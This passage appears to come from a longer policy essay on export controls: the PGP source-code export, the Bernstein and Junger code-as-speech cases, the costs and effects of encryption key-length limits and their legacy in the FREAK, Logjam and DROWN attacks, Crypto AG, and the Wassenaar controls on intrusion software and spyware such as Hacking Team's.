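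More than 70 people across Europe spent over 1,000 hours scanning and proofreading, or about ten minutes a page and two working days per volunteer, according to the project's own account, quoted in Financial Cryptography (2008). By mid-August the code was on a University of Oslo website. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997) said it was unclear whether any American court had approved this way of exporting software.

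The next version, PGP 5.5, also took less effort. Schumacher and a colleague, Teun Nijssen, scanned and checked it by themselves. They finished so fast that Camphausen wrote to ask how they had managed it (*Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading*, 1998).

Someone had already put a copy of version 5 on a Dutch server, presumably after exporting it illegally, and anyone willing to use that copy could do so. The scanned version probably mattered more to users such as companies and universities that did not want to distribute smuggled software.

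### What the courts held

Besides Karn, two academics challenged the controls on source code in court. In 1992, Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department about Snuffle, a small encryption program he had written, and a paper describing it. The department decided the program was a munition, and he sued.

On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel held that the export controls violated the First Amendment when officials applied them to source code. It also held that a court could not separate the controls on other encryption products from the unconstitutional part, so the government stood to lose its controls on those products too. But one of the two judges in the majority, quoted in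 IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, accepted the dissenter's point that source code also controls computers and that the First Amendment does not protect it in that role. He thought the Supreme Court might need to review the case.

The ruling lasted less than five months. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges, and the court's active judges voted to grant one. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the court returned the case to the trial court. Bernstein filed a new complaint that the rules were still too burdensome (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*), but the case ended in 2003 without a final appellate ruling.

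Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code without a licence, but he might need one to export the book in electronic form. The trial court ruled against him because it considered source code more functional than expressive.

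The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision in 2000. Chief Judge Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger, Plaintiff-appellant, v. William Daley*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but which musicians use to communicate. Programmers likewise exchange ideas in source code, so the First Amendment protects it. This reasoning depends on people being able to read the code, so it is unclear how far it would extend to a file of AI model weights.

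The court said that national security can outweigh the interest in free expression, but the government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will actually reduce it. The evidence did not settle the matter, and the government had just changed the rules, so the court sent the case back to the trial court without striking down the export controls.

The *Bernstein* opinion, which people usually mean when they say the courts settled that "code is speech", was withdrawn and binds no court. The panel did say that the First Amendment protects source code, and *Privacy's Defenders Podcast* (Richman, 2026) presents the ruling as a precedent that underpins the internet. The podcast's publisher, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), is the digital rights group that backed Bernstein, and it reported the withdrawal at the time (EFF, 1999). *Junger* better supports the claim that code is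 speech, but it binds federal courts in only four states and lets the government regulate protected code if it can justify the restriction.

If *Junger* had continued, the spread of PGP would probably have become important evidence. The government would have had to explain how requiring a licence for a professor's teaching examples reduced any harm when foreigners could download a complete encryption program from Oslo. Judge Richey had refused to consider that kind of argument in 1996. The Sixth Circuit's test seems to require courts to consider it, but the government relaxed the rules before any court had to decide.

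### Why one careful supplier was not enough

PGP would have been hard to contain even if the government had won every case. Zimmermann had built it from published methods, so another programmer could have written something similar if he had stopped. The NSA was apparently more worried about others learning to write such software than about PGP itself. Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the agency, told Zimmermann in 2004 that it had feared PGP's source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. Zimmermann is the only source for this conversation, but the concern makes sense, since someone who understands the source code can write new products that are not yet on any control list.

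PGP was also easy to copy, and many people wanted to. In *My Secret Life with Phil Zimmermann*, Garfinkel recalls that in March 1993 Zimmermann stopped him in a hallway, took him to his hotel room and asked whether he had brought a laptop. Others copied the program because they worked with political activists or enjoyed improving it. They didn't need Zimmermann's permission or help, so officials could not stop them by threatening him.

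MIT distributed the free version in the United States. To obey the rules, it limited its download page to Americans and tried to block requests from abroad. The copy on the Dutch server appeared anyway, because any American who downloaded the program could pass it on.

A file is much harder to keep in the country when many people have it. Suppose each person with a copy independently has a one in a thousand chance of sending it abroad. If ten employees have the file, the chance that none of them sends it is 0.999<sup>10</sup>, or about 99 percent. If 10,000 people have downloaded it, the chance is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about one in 22,000. Once a single copy has left the country, people abroad can copy it from one another, however carefully the remaining Americans follow the rules.

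## Did the encryption controls buy time, and at what cost?

By August 1997, anyone abroad could download a complete encryption program from Oslo. Yet in January 2000, when the United States relaxed its rules, more than 40 percent of encrypted websites outside the country offered only weak encryption, according to Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress*. Most of the argument over the controls had been about what encryption people could get, but Netcraft's survey of web servers measured what they used.

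### Counting foreign products

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The George Washington University team started from a list of 656 foreign products that a security company had compiled between 1993 and 1997. In three weeks they added 149 more, most of which they found with web search engines. They also posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and looked through trade magazines. At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used a cipher with longer keys than DES.

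The true number was probably higher, since the search lasted only three weeks. However, the team updated only some of the older entries, so the list may also have included products no longer on sale. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which by then employed Zimmermann. These ties are a reason to be careful with the conclusions people drew from the count, though not to doubt the count itself.

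Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* and found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. They gathered about 600 entries from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the software site GitHub. Hardly any product from 1999 was still on the list. They attribute the smaller foreign total to the internet, because users who can download a program from anywhere need fewer local ones. They also call both totals lower bounds, so the drop from 805 foreign products to 546 may not mean much.

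According to Schneier and colleagues, the 1999 survey showed that the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption worldwide. But a count of products can't show that without an estimate of how many there would have been without the controls. The Commerce Department and the NSA had concluded the opposite in their joint study, which found that strong export controls in the United States and other major countries were slowing the growth of the international market (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Releases Study on the International Market for Encryption Software*, 1996).

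The controls also led to some of the foreign products that critics cited as evidence against them. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold banks the 128-bit encryption that the export versions of American browsers lacked. By 1998 it had half the European internet banking market, according to a government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues.

### Quality and use

The NSA tested 28 foreign programs for the joint study and found some less secure than their makers claimed, according to *EPIC* (1996), a summary that circulated on a mailing list. Hoffman and colleagues had bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged them about as good as American ones on average, but published no test results. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, argued that foreign products were as good or better, mainly because the mathematics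 was known everywhere. The 2016 survey also found no difference in quality, but it relied on marketing material.

Wolfe was right about the mathematics. When the US government asked for a successor to DES in 1997, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad, and so did the eventual winner. But a program can use an excellent cipher and still choose its keys badly or leave an unencrypted copy of the message on the disk. The joint study found that customers could not check how strong a product was, so they sometimes chose a foreign one because it was labeled as stronger.

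A product count also doesn't measure how many people use each product. The 2016 list has one line each for ArduinoSpritzCipher, a free programming tool from Algeria for small hobby computers, and OpenSSL, which much of the web relied on for encryption. Someone who wants to hide from the police needs only one good product, so the length of the list hardly matters to them after the first few entries. Most people never choose an encryption product. They use whatever comes with their browser or phone, and in the 1990s that software was mostly American.

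Schneier and colleagues make a similar point against laws that would force companies to build in back doors. They write that clever criminals would switch to foreign products, and the law would mainly affect people who did not care enough to switch. This is a strong objection for the police, but a control that affects only the people who don't switch may still be useful to an agency that searches foreign communications in bulk, because those people produce most of the traffic.

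### Twelve seconds, nine days

The key-length limits determined how much work an eavesdropper had to do. In 1997 officials told Congress that they could not break even 56-bit DES. When FBI director Louis Freeh asked NSA deputy director William Crowell how long a $3 million Cray supercomputer would need to break one message, Crowell replied, "64 bits, 7,000 years."

The EFF built a machine to prove them wrong. An ordinary personal computer controlled about 1,500 custom chips, which tried keys in parallel and discarded nearly all the wrong ones. The computer then checked the remaining keys. Fewer than ten people worked on the machine, all part-time, and it cost less than $250,000, according to EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998).

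In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours. It had tried 24.8 percent of the possible keys, at an average of 88.8 billion a second, and had reached 92.6 billion by the end. At a round 90 billion keys a second, a search through every possible key would take:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
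| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> years |

On average, the right key turns up halfway through the search. One such machine could therefore open about 14,000 messages a day if they used 40-bit keys, but only about 80 a year if they used 56-bit keys. The chips worked only on DES, so these rates are a rough guide to what a similar machine could do against RC2 or RC4, the ciphers in 40-bit export products.

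Crowell may have been right about a Cray, but a Cray was the wrong machine for searching keys. For $3 million, Freeh could have bought 12 machines like the EFF's, which together would have searched all 64-bit keys in about six and a half months. In January 1999, the EFF's machine and nearly 100,000 computers on the internet found another DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*. JCP, a British software company, soon told customers that amateurs had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours.

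By this calculation, the 40-bit limit looks effective as an intelligence measure. It kept casual snoops from reading a foreign company's messages, but any organization with a few hundred thousand dollars, including criminals and other countries' spies, could decrypt them one at a time. The government freed 56-bit products from most restrictions in September 1998, two months after a small group of volunteers and engineers had shown that they could break 56-bit DES in days. The timing doesn't prove why officials acted, but by then they were giving up less access to foreign messages than the increase from 40 to 56 bits suggests.

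This approach no longer worked against 128-bit keys. A billion of the EFF's machines would need about 120 billion years to try them all. If the price of computing halves every 18 months, an eavesdropper can break keys one bit longer for the same money after each halving, so getting from DES's 56 bits to 128 would take 108 years. Customers who could go straight to 128 bits had no reason to accept the gradual increases that the National Research Council had recommended.

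### Weak by default

Netscape designed SSL, the system that encrypts web connections, in 1995, when American companies could easily export only 40-bit encryption. A browser that connects to a secure website sends a list of the ciphers it can use, and the server picks one that it also supports. Export browsers listed only weak ciphers, so a bank in Munich whose server supported strong encryption still had to use 40-bit encryption with customers who had those browsers. The bank could avoid this by adding software like Brokat's, which strengthened the browser's encryption for the length of the visit.

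The effects of the export rules outlasted the rules themselves. *Beware of Web servers' weak security standards* (Livingston, 2000) reported that Eric Murray, a security consultant, tested 8,081 secure servers in 2000 and rated 31.5 percent of them weak. Murray's category also included servers with expired certificates and an outdated version of SSL, so the export rules were only part of the cause. According to Apache Today's *Weak Security Found in Many Web Servers*, he saw no reason for anyone to keep a server that supported only 40-bit encryption now that stronger products could be exported.

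Two years later many owners had still not changed their servers' keys. A Netcraft survey found that 18 percent of secure servers had short public keys (Leyden, 2002). The share was under 16 percent in North America, over 25 percent in most European countries and over 40 percent in France. Some of these keys were short enough to break with modest equipment. According to eWeek's *SSL Keys Coming Up Short*, a student had found a way to break a 512-bit public key in about three weeks on a single off-the-shelf server.

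Netcraft's *Crypto regulations cast long shadow* blamed both American export rules and other countries' own laws for short keys. France had restricted domestic use of encryption until shortly before, so its figure is weak evidence of the effect of American policy. The gap of about ten percentage points between North America and most of Europe is better evidence. It may understate the effect of the controls, because companies often sold the weak version to Americans too. But nearly one in six North American servers also had a short key, although no law had ever required it, and carelessness must account for many of those.

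Diffie and Landau give other reasons why encryption spread slowly. It was hard to build into communication systems without leaving gaps, it required a large upfront investment, and most of its benefit came only when nearly everyone used it. They wrote that even after the controls ended, encryption protected only a minuscule fraction of the world's communications. They see political opposition as a further obstacle to a market that was already weak. If they are right, the controls lengthened a delay that would have been considerable anyway.

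The same difficulty affects their claim that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years. A control on something almost nobody is trying to buy will always seem to work. The 1990s are a much better test because there was finally demand for encryption.

### Lost sales

The Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T, sponsored a study that predicted the controls would cause losses of up to $60 billion in 2000, or 30 percent of expected American computer system sales. *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (DRG, 1996), a mailing-list post that passed on a newspaper item, is the source for these figures. The estimate assumes that a customer who cannot get good encryption will buy the whole computer system elsewhere.

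Selling encryption could lead to other sales. Encryption brought in at most 10 percent of Brokat's revenue, but it had won the company its first customers, who then bought other banking software. Still, the $60 billion estimate is hard to believe, because a 1995 study put the exports lost to all American dual-use controls, including those on supercomputers and machine tools, at between $10 billion and $40 billion.

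The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, published lower figures in April 1998. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports an estimated cost of at least $35 billion over five years. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh, 1998) reports an upper figure of $96 billion, or $140 billion if the government also required key escrow. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate of $200 million to $2 billion a year, which some people compare with these sums, covers the cost to consumers of key escrow, a different policy.

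Lost sales also overstate what a country loses. Engineers who do not build encryption products for export build something else, and the country loses only the difference in value. Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, estimated for the Congressional Research Service that the loss to the economy was between 5 and 35 percent of the lost sales. The Economic Strategy Institute's range works out at $7 billion to $19 billion a year. If all of that were lost exports, the economy would have lost about $350 million to $6.7 billion a year, or less than 0.1 percent of American output at the time.

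Elwell also considered whether export controls might slow long-term growth by discouraging research, but thought the evidence too uncertain to estimate the effect. People who believed the controls did slow growth this way worried about cases like Brokat. None of these estimates includes the harm to people whose messages or card numbers were poorly protected, which nobody seems to have measured.

### Fifteen years in the software

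Most websites eventually stopped relying on weak encryption alone. Netcraft later surveyed the 20,000 busiest secure sites and found fewer than 40 that supported only weak encryption. But many servers that normally used strong encryption would still accept the old export ciphers if a browser requested them. Software makers had kept these options so that old browsers would still work, and few people remembered they were there.

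In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a café's wireless connection, could intercept a browser's request and change it to ask for export-grade encryption. The server would answer with a 512-bit public key. The browser should have refused a key it hadn't asked for, but a flaw in several popular browsers made them accept it. The attacker could then break the key, which by 2015 took hours on rented computers, and read the connection. Many servers used the same weak key for a long time, so the attacker could use the result again. More than a third of servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply an export key.

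Logjam, which followed in May, used the same trick against another way of agreeing on keys. The flaw was in the protocol, not the browser, which had no reliable way to notice that someone had changed its request. Many servers also used the same few large prime numbers, so an attacker could do most of the computation once for each prime and then break individual connections in minutes. About 8 percent of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

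DROWN, in March 2016, was worse because it affected even people with up-to-date browsers. The attacker records strongly encrypted connections, then sends altered pieces of them to a server that has the same private key but still accepts the 1995 version of SSL. The server replies using 40-bit export encryption, which is weak enough for the attacker to try every key. Each reply reveals a little, and after enough of them the attacker can decrypt one of the recorded connections. About a third of all servers that offered encrypted web connections were vulnerable, some only because a forgotten mail server shared their key.

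These shares measure how many sites were exposed. It is unknown how many criminals or spies had used the attacks before researchers found them and warned software makers. Server owners also had 15 years to switch off the old ciphers. But the ciphers were in the software only because the export rules had required a weak version, and the people they exposed in 2015 included Americans, whom the rules were meant to protect.

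### Owning the supplier

While the State Department was refusing licences for strong encryption, American intelligence was selling weak encryption to foreign governments. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. The agencies arranged for some of the machines to have hidden weaknesses so that they could read customers' messages. The company sold to more than 100 countries. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the business until 2018. Journalists revealed the operation in February 2020 after obtaining internal histories of it.

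According to Diffie and Landau, the few companies that made cipher machines were the main suppliers to countries that could not make their own. Such a market suits this kind of operation well. A buyer who is refused a licence knows to look elsewhere, but a government that has just taken delivery of a Swiss machine has no reason to. In a product survey, the same machine would count as a foreign alternative beyond American control.

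The operation depended on customers who trusted the seller and could not judge what they were buying. The Soviet Union and China, the two most important targets, never bought from the company. The operation would also have been much harder to repeat with open-source software, where a suspicious customer can read the code, or with millions of private users who choose among hundreds of suppliers. By 1999 Cybernetica, an Estonian company, was already using trust as a selling point, promising customers that its product had no back doors and offering to prove it.

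### How much delay

The controls hardly delayed determined individuals, who could use PGP from 1991. A foreign intelligence service could presumably write its own software or hire someone who could. The controls probably delayed large banks by about two years, since web encryption arrived in 1995 and Brokat had customers such as Deutsche Bank by the spring of 1997.

Ordinary web users outside the United States waited longest. Many had only 40-bit encryption from 1995 until the rules changed in 2000, and some were limited to it for another year or two because server owners were slow to upgrade. The controls seem to have delayed strong encryption for these users by about five years, though the figure should be somewhat lower if adoption would have been slow anyway. An estimate of ten years or more would have to include the time before the web, when few of these people would probably have used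 encryption at all.

Five years of weak encryption on foreign websites had some value for the NSA, but much less for the police. Outsiders can estimate the length of the delay and part of its cost, but they can't estimate its value because how much the NSA learned from that traffic is still secret.

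## How did hacking tools come under export control?

After restricting encryption software, which protects messages, governments tried to control exports of software that breaks into phones and computers to read the messages on them.

During the Arab Spring of 2011, protesters and journalists found European surveillance products, or offers to sell them, in the offices of Egyptian and Libyan security services. Eurasia Review's *Exporting Surveillance* names two such products, Hacking Team's Remote Control System and Gamma International's FinFisher, which can help the police but are a problem in countries without the rule of law. It also mentions reports that Ethiopia had used European products to spy on people living in the United States and Britain. Exporting countries therefore had reason to protect their own residents as well as foreign dissidents.

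The Wassenaar Arrangement (2013) held its annual plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December, where its 41 members added two kinds of product to the dual-use list: tools for breaking into devices, and systems that monitor internet traffic on a national scale. The first entry began as a British proposal on "offensive cyber tools". Omanovic (2013), in *International agreement reached controlling export of mass and intrusive surveillance technology*, took this to mean malware and rootkits, which hide deep in a device and keep control of it. Neither entry banned anything, but companies would need licences and governments would report transfers to the other members, as the journalist Guest explained soon afterwards.

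### What counts as intrusion software

The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the first American draft of the new controls, contains the agreed definition of "intrusion software". Under the first of its two tests, a program must be specially designed or modified to hide from "monitoring tools", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", the techniques that stop hostile code from running. One such technique is the sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the device. Another shuffles the places in memory where a program keeps its parts, so that an attacker can't aim at a known address.

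Second, the program must either take or change data on the device, or change how another program normally runs so that the other program carries out instructions from outside. The device can be a computer, a phone or a smart meter.

Spyware that escapes a phone's sandbox and copies its messages meets both tests. A program that copies files without hiding or bypassing any protection fails the first test, and one that only evades an antivirus program fails the second. The definition also explicitly excludes some ordinary software, including debuggers (used to find faults in programs), tools for analysing how a finished program works, copy protection, and software for tracing lost equipment.

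Neither test depends on whether the network's owner gave permission. A program that evades antivirus software and copies files is intrusion software whether the person running it is a thief or someone the owner hired to test the network.

### The tools but not the exploit

Wassenaar's members listed equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself. They also listed the technology, meaning the technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software.

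The operator of a typical government spyware product chooses a target, and the product builds a program for that person's phone, delivers it through, for example, a malicious link, and collects the data it sends back. The program on the phone is intrusion software and is not controlled, but the rest of the product needs an export licence. If the phone program were also controlled, a journalist who flew abroad with an infected phone would be exporting a listed item without knowing it.

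But security companies use much the same tools. In a penetration test, a company attacks a client's network, with the client's consent, to find weak points. The testers also need software that builds, delivers and commands intrusion software. The American government acknowledged in its draft that the new entries would include penetration-testing products.

Some code runs on a target's device and also commands other intrusion software. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats such code as intrusion software in its *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022), so the new entries do not cover it, even though it does what the controlled tools do.

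The entry for technology caused the most trouble. Members had controlled the knowledge needed to write an exploit, though not the exploit itself, and a researcher who reports a flaw usually has to explain how the exploit works.

### Watching a whole country

The internet surveillance entry is much narrower. The system must work on a "carrier class" network, which the Bureau of Industry and Security explains as one that carries an entire city's or country's traffic. It must analyse what people send, extract the content and details such as the sender, and index what it extracts. It must also be designed to search by personal details, such as a name or telephone number, and to map a person's contacts. The entry does not cover a system that lacks even one of these five functions, or one that can only watch a campus or a few people at a time. Under the American draft, however, a company could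 not sell an incomplete system if it knew that the buyer would add the missing parts.

This narrow entry leaves out a good deal of surveillance, as Privacy International, a campaign group that supported the controls, conceded in a statement published by IFEX that "cautiously welcomed" both entries. But the narrow wording also kept firewalls and ordinary network equipment off the list. When the American draft appeared, this entry drew far fewer complaints than the one on intrusion software.

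### The American draft of 2015

Some countries put the new entries into law faster than others. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that new entries take effect at once in Israel, which is not a member, because its export law refers to the Wassenaar list "as periodically updated". The European Union added the 2013 entries to its own list at the end of 2014. BIS published its draft on 20 May 2015.

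The draft required a licence for every country except Canada, and almost the only exemption was for exports to or for the US government. BIS would look favourably on sales to American companies' subsidiaries outside certain countries, to some commercial partners in allied countries, and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It would decide other cases one by one, considering human rights among other factors. But it would normally refuse a licence for any tool that had or supported rootkit or "zero-day" capability. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Applicants had to describe their product's functions in a letter, and BIS could ask for source code.

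BIS also wanted to move penetration testing products that use encryption under the new entries. Their makers would lose an exception in the encryption rules that let them export without individual licences, though BIS expected to make up for this by issuing broad licences. It admitted that it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked companies for that information.

Suppose a researcher in Chicago finds a flaw in a router made by a company in Munich. She wants to send the company a short exploit to prove the flaw is real, along with her unpublished notes on how the exploit gets past the router's protections. She also wants to send a program she wrote that generates and delivers variants of the exploit, so the company can test its repair.

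Under the draft, she could send the exploit without a licence, but her notes would need one because BIS counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology. She could not use the easier route for commercial partners, which required a contract between the foreign company and an American one. The program would also need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse because the program exploited an unfixed flaw. Showing her notes to an Indian colleague in her own laboratory would be a deemed export and need another licence.

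She could, however, post the notes on a public website without a licence, because the publication exemption would cover them. Attackers could then read them before the company had fixed the flaw. The draft therefore made it legally simpler to publish the flaw than to report it only to the company.

### The comments

The Federal Register shows 264 comments on the government's website, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) gives the figure as "almost 300". The difference may be comments sent by e-mail or on paper. Commenters complained that the entries were too broad, described the intended products inaccurately and placed a licensing burden on legitimate business. They also warned that the control on technology could cripple security research. Members of Congress, academics and civil society groups were worried as well. Steptoe's *Proposed Cybersecurity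 Export Rule* called the licensing burden "potentially prohibitive".

BIS had estimated that an application took 58 minutes to prepare, but the wait for a decision would have mattered more. BIS took an average of 38 days to decide in 2023. Even at that speed, the Munich company's customers would have used a vulnerable router for five more weeks while officials considered a licence they had no reason to refuse.

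Defenders of the controls saw the entries as a beginning. In 2013 Privacy International called the recognition that something had to be done a foundation to build on. Without an entry on the list, officials had little occasion to examine a sale of spyware to a foreign security service before it happened. BIS has since addressed several of the researchers' fears. Published software is exempt, exploits are not on the list, and no company has to hand over its zero-day exploits to get a licence.

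The 2015 draft already exempted published code and exploits, so some of the alarm about exploits was misplaced. But the draft's own explanation confirmed that a researcher would need a licence to share her notes privately, so the critics were right about the control on technology. The controls on tools survived with narrower wording, which supports the defenders' view that a government can control the product without controlling the research, at least in the text of its rules.

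### Back to Vienna

The United States returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the entries instead of revising the BIS draft. The members published three changes in December 2017.

They replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it with "command and control". The old wording, read literally, might have covered a laboratory program built to exchange messages with captured malware. They also exempted software whose only function is to install updates with the owner's permission, and technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with those responsible for dealing with it.

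BIS published its new rule on 21 October 2021. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, it took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the meeting in Vienna. The rule keeps the tools on the list but adds an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies send them to most destinations without a licence. The exception was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

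The researcher in Chicago can now send all three items to Munich. The Bureau of Industry and Security answers almost exactly her question: she needs no licence to disclose the flaw, the exploit or the accompanying information privately to a foreign maker. If the router came from China, which is in a group of countries that the United States treats as a security concern, the answer would depend on who received what:

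| Recipient | Exploit | Unpublished notes | Program that builds and delivers exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker in Munich | No licence | No licence | No licence, under ACE |
| Private maker in China that will fix the flaw | No licence | No licence | No licence, under ACE |
| Chinese government agency that will fix the flaw | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Private researcher in China with no part in the repair | No licence | Licence | Licence |

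These answers assume that no other rule applies, such as the Entity List or the ITAR, which can cover exploits for military attacks. Nobody can use ACE if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the tool on someone's system without permission. The exception therefore depends on permission, which is not part of the definition of intrusion software. The American rule now depends largely on who receives the tool, as the encryption rule did after 2000.

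The rules treat private researchers in China worse than anyone else in the table. The disclosure exemption covers only people responsible for fixing a flaw, but much security research consists of specialists learning from one another's unpublished work. Americans can still publish their findings, but they may need a licence to discuss a technique privately with a Chinese colleague.

### How much the rule changed

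The 2021 rule leaves most penetration testing products with working encryption under the encryption rules, so their makers keep the exception that the 2015 draft would have removed. The rule does not control services. A tester who attacks a consenting foreign client's network from a server in the United States exports nothing, because the software stays in the country.

BIS expected the rule to produce only 170 new licence applications a year, among roughly 2,000 affected shipments, and put the annual cost of the paperwork at $2,520. It based 120 of the 170 applications on shipment records and derived the other 50 from the total value of American computer and telecommunications service exports. For those 50, it assumed that 0.03 percent of the resulting shipments would need a licence, but gave no basis for that percentage.

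DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) was less optimistic, describing ACE as so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow range of exports. In one of BIS's own examples, an American specialist may train the security staff of a partner company in a country like China without a licence. If the partner also invites a few government officials, the specialist needs a licence before sharing controlled software with the group. BIS and DLA Piper may both be right, because BIS's paperwork estimate leaves out the cost of legal advice, and an exporter can spend a lot on advice only to learn that it doesn't need a licence.

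### Europe's clause for unlisted products

An export control list covers only the products its drafters anticipated, and companies can change their surveillance products faster than Wassenaar's members can agree on new wording. Catch-all controls are meant to fill such gaps, but SIPRI explains that, apart from weapons of mass destruction, they generally cover only military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. They would usually not cover a new surveillance product sold to the police of a repressive country that is not under an embargo.

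Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which has applied since September 2021, closes part of this gap. It defines "cyber-surveillance items" broadly, as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from their devices and networks. An exporter needs a licence even for an unlisted product of this kind if the authorities say that the buyer may intend to use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

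The regulation also requires national authorities to consider the EU's criteria for arms exports when deciding whether to license listed products. One of these criteria is respect for human rights in the destination country. Authorities don't have to refuse a sale on that ground, and each member state still issues its own licences.

The clause for unlisted products works only if someone knows what the buyer intends, so an exporter that asks its customers few questions will have little to report. The regulation lets member states pass laws that require a licence when the exporter merely suspects a forbidden use. Still, officials can use the clause to control a product that nobody had imagined in 2013, without waiting for Wassenaar members to agree on a definition.

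### A list that needs Russia's consent

Russia can veto new Wassenaar entries and has done so. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has been one of the countries the other members most want to keep technology from, but they still have to negotiate controls with it.

The Wassenaar Arrangement still works to some extent. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) reported that members had "updated and improved" the control lists that year. But governments have introduced some of the most important new controls outside it. In September 2024 the United States put quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment on its own list, with an exception for exports to countries that adopted equivalent controls. Britain, France, Japan and others introduced similar national controls.

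These countries can act quickly because they need only one another's agreement. Their controls can also work without Russia's participation for products that few countries make, such as advanced chip-making equipment. Hacking tools are harder to control because a small company almost anywhere can write them, and a buyer can buy from a supplier in a country that hasn't joined.

Because Wassenaar's members decide by consensus, a badly worded entry is also hard to fix. If they had adopted the 2013 wording in 2023, the United States would have needed Russia's consent to exempt researchers who report flaws. It could still have softened the effect at home, as it did with ACE, but researchers elsewhere would have depended on their own governments to do the same. SIPRI has suggested new entries for sensitive AI technologies such as facial recognition, either at EU level or in Wassenaar, where Russia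 could veto them.

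## Why did licensing not stop the trade in spyware and exploits?

A licence requirement prevents a sale only if officials refuse the application. Hacking Team in Italy and NSO Group in Israel, two of the best-known spyware makers of the 2010s, sold to repressive governments with the permission of the Italian and Israeli governments. Other companies split their business among several countries, so no single licensing office could see or stop all of it. People also stole or copied some hacking tools, which then reached new users without a sale that officials could have refused.

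### Sales that governments approved

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold its Remote Control System to police forces and intelligence agencies. In March 2014 the campaign group Privacy International warned Italian officials that the product gave its user access to all the data on a device and control of its camera, according to the group's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*. It cited evidence from Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware, that authoritarian governments, including those of Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt, were using the product. The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software was not yet in European law, so Privacy International asked the officials to use a catch-all control.

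The ministry froze the company's exports that autumn but lifted the freeze after the company lobbied officials. Hacking Team then held a "global" licence, which let it sell to a list of countries without applying separately for each sale. The licence covered 46 countries and was due to expire on 30 April 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*. The chief executive said the company had not exported to all of them.

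In July 2015 a hacker published the company's internal e-mails, which documented sales to customers including Sudan. The ministry did not revoke the licence until 2016, when it said the licence was no longer in the public interest. By then the torture and killing of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, had damaged Italy's relations with Egypt, and an Italian reporter suggested that this damage was part of the reason for the revocation.

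Hacking Team now had to ask permission for each sale outside the European Union. Its spokesman said in Dark Reading's *Hacking Team's License To Sell Spyware Outside Europe Revoked* that the company kept its approvals inside the EU and expected to receive new ones for other countries. Italian officials had known for two years what the product did and who was using it. They could have examined each sale, but chose a licence that did not require it.

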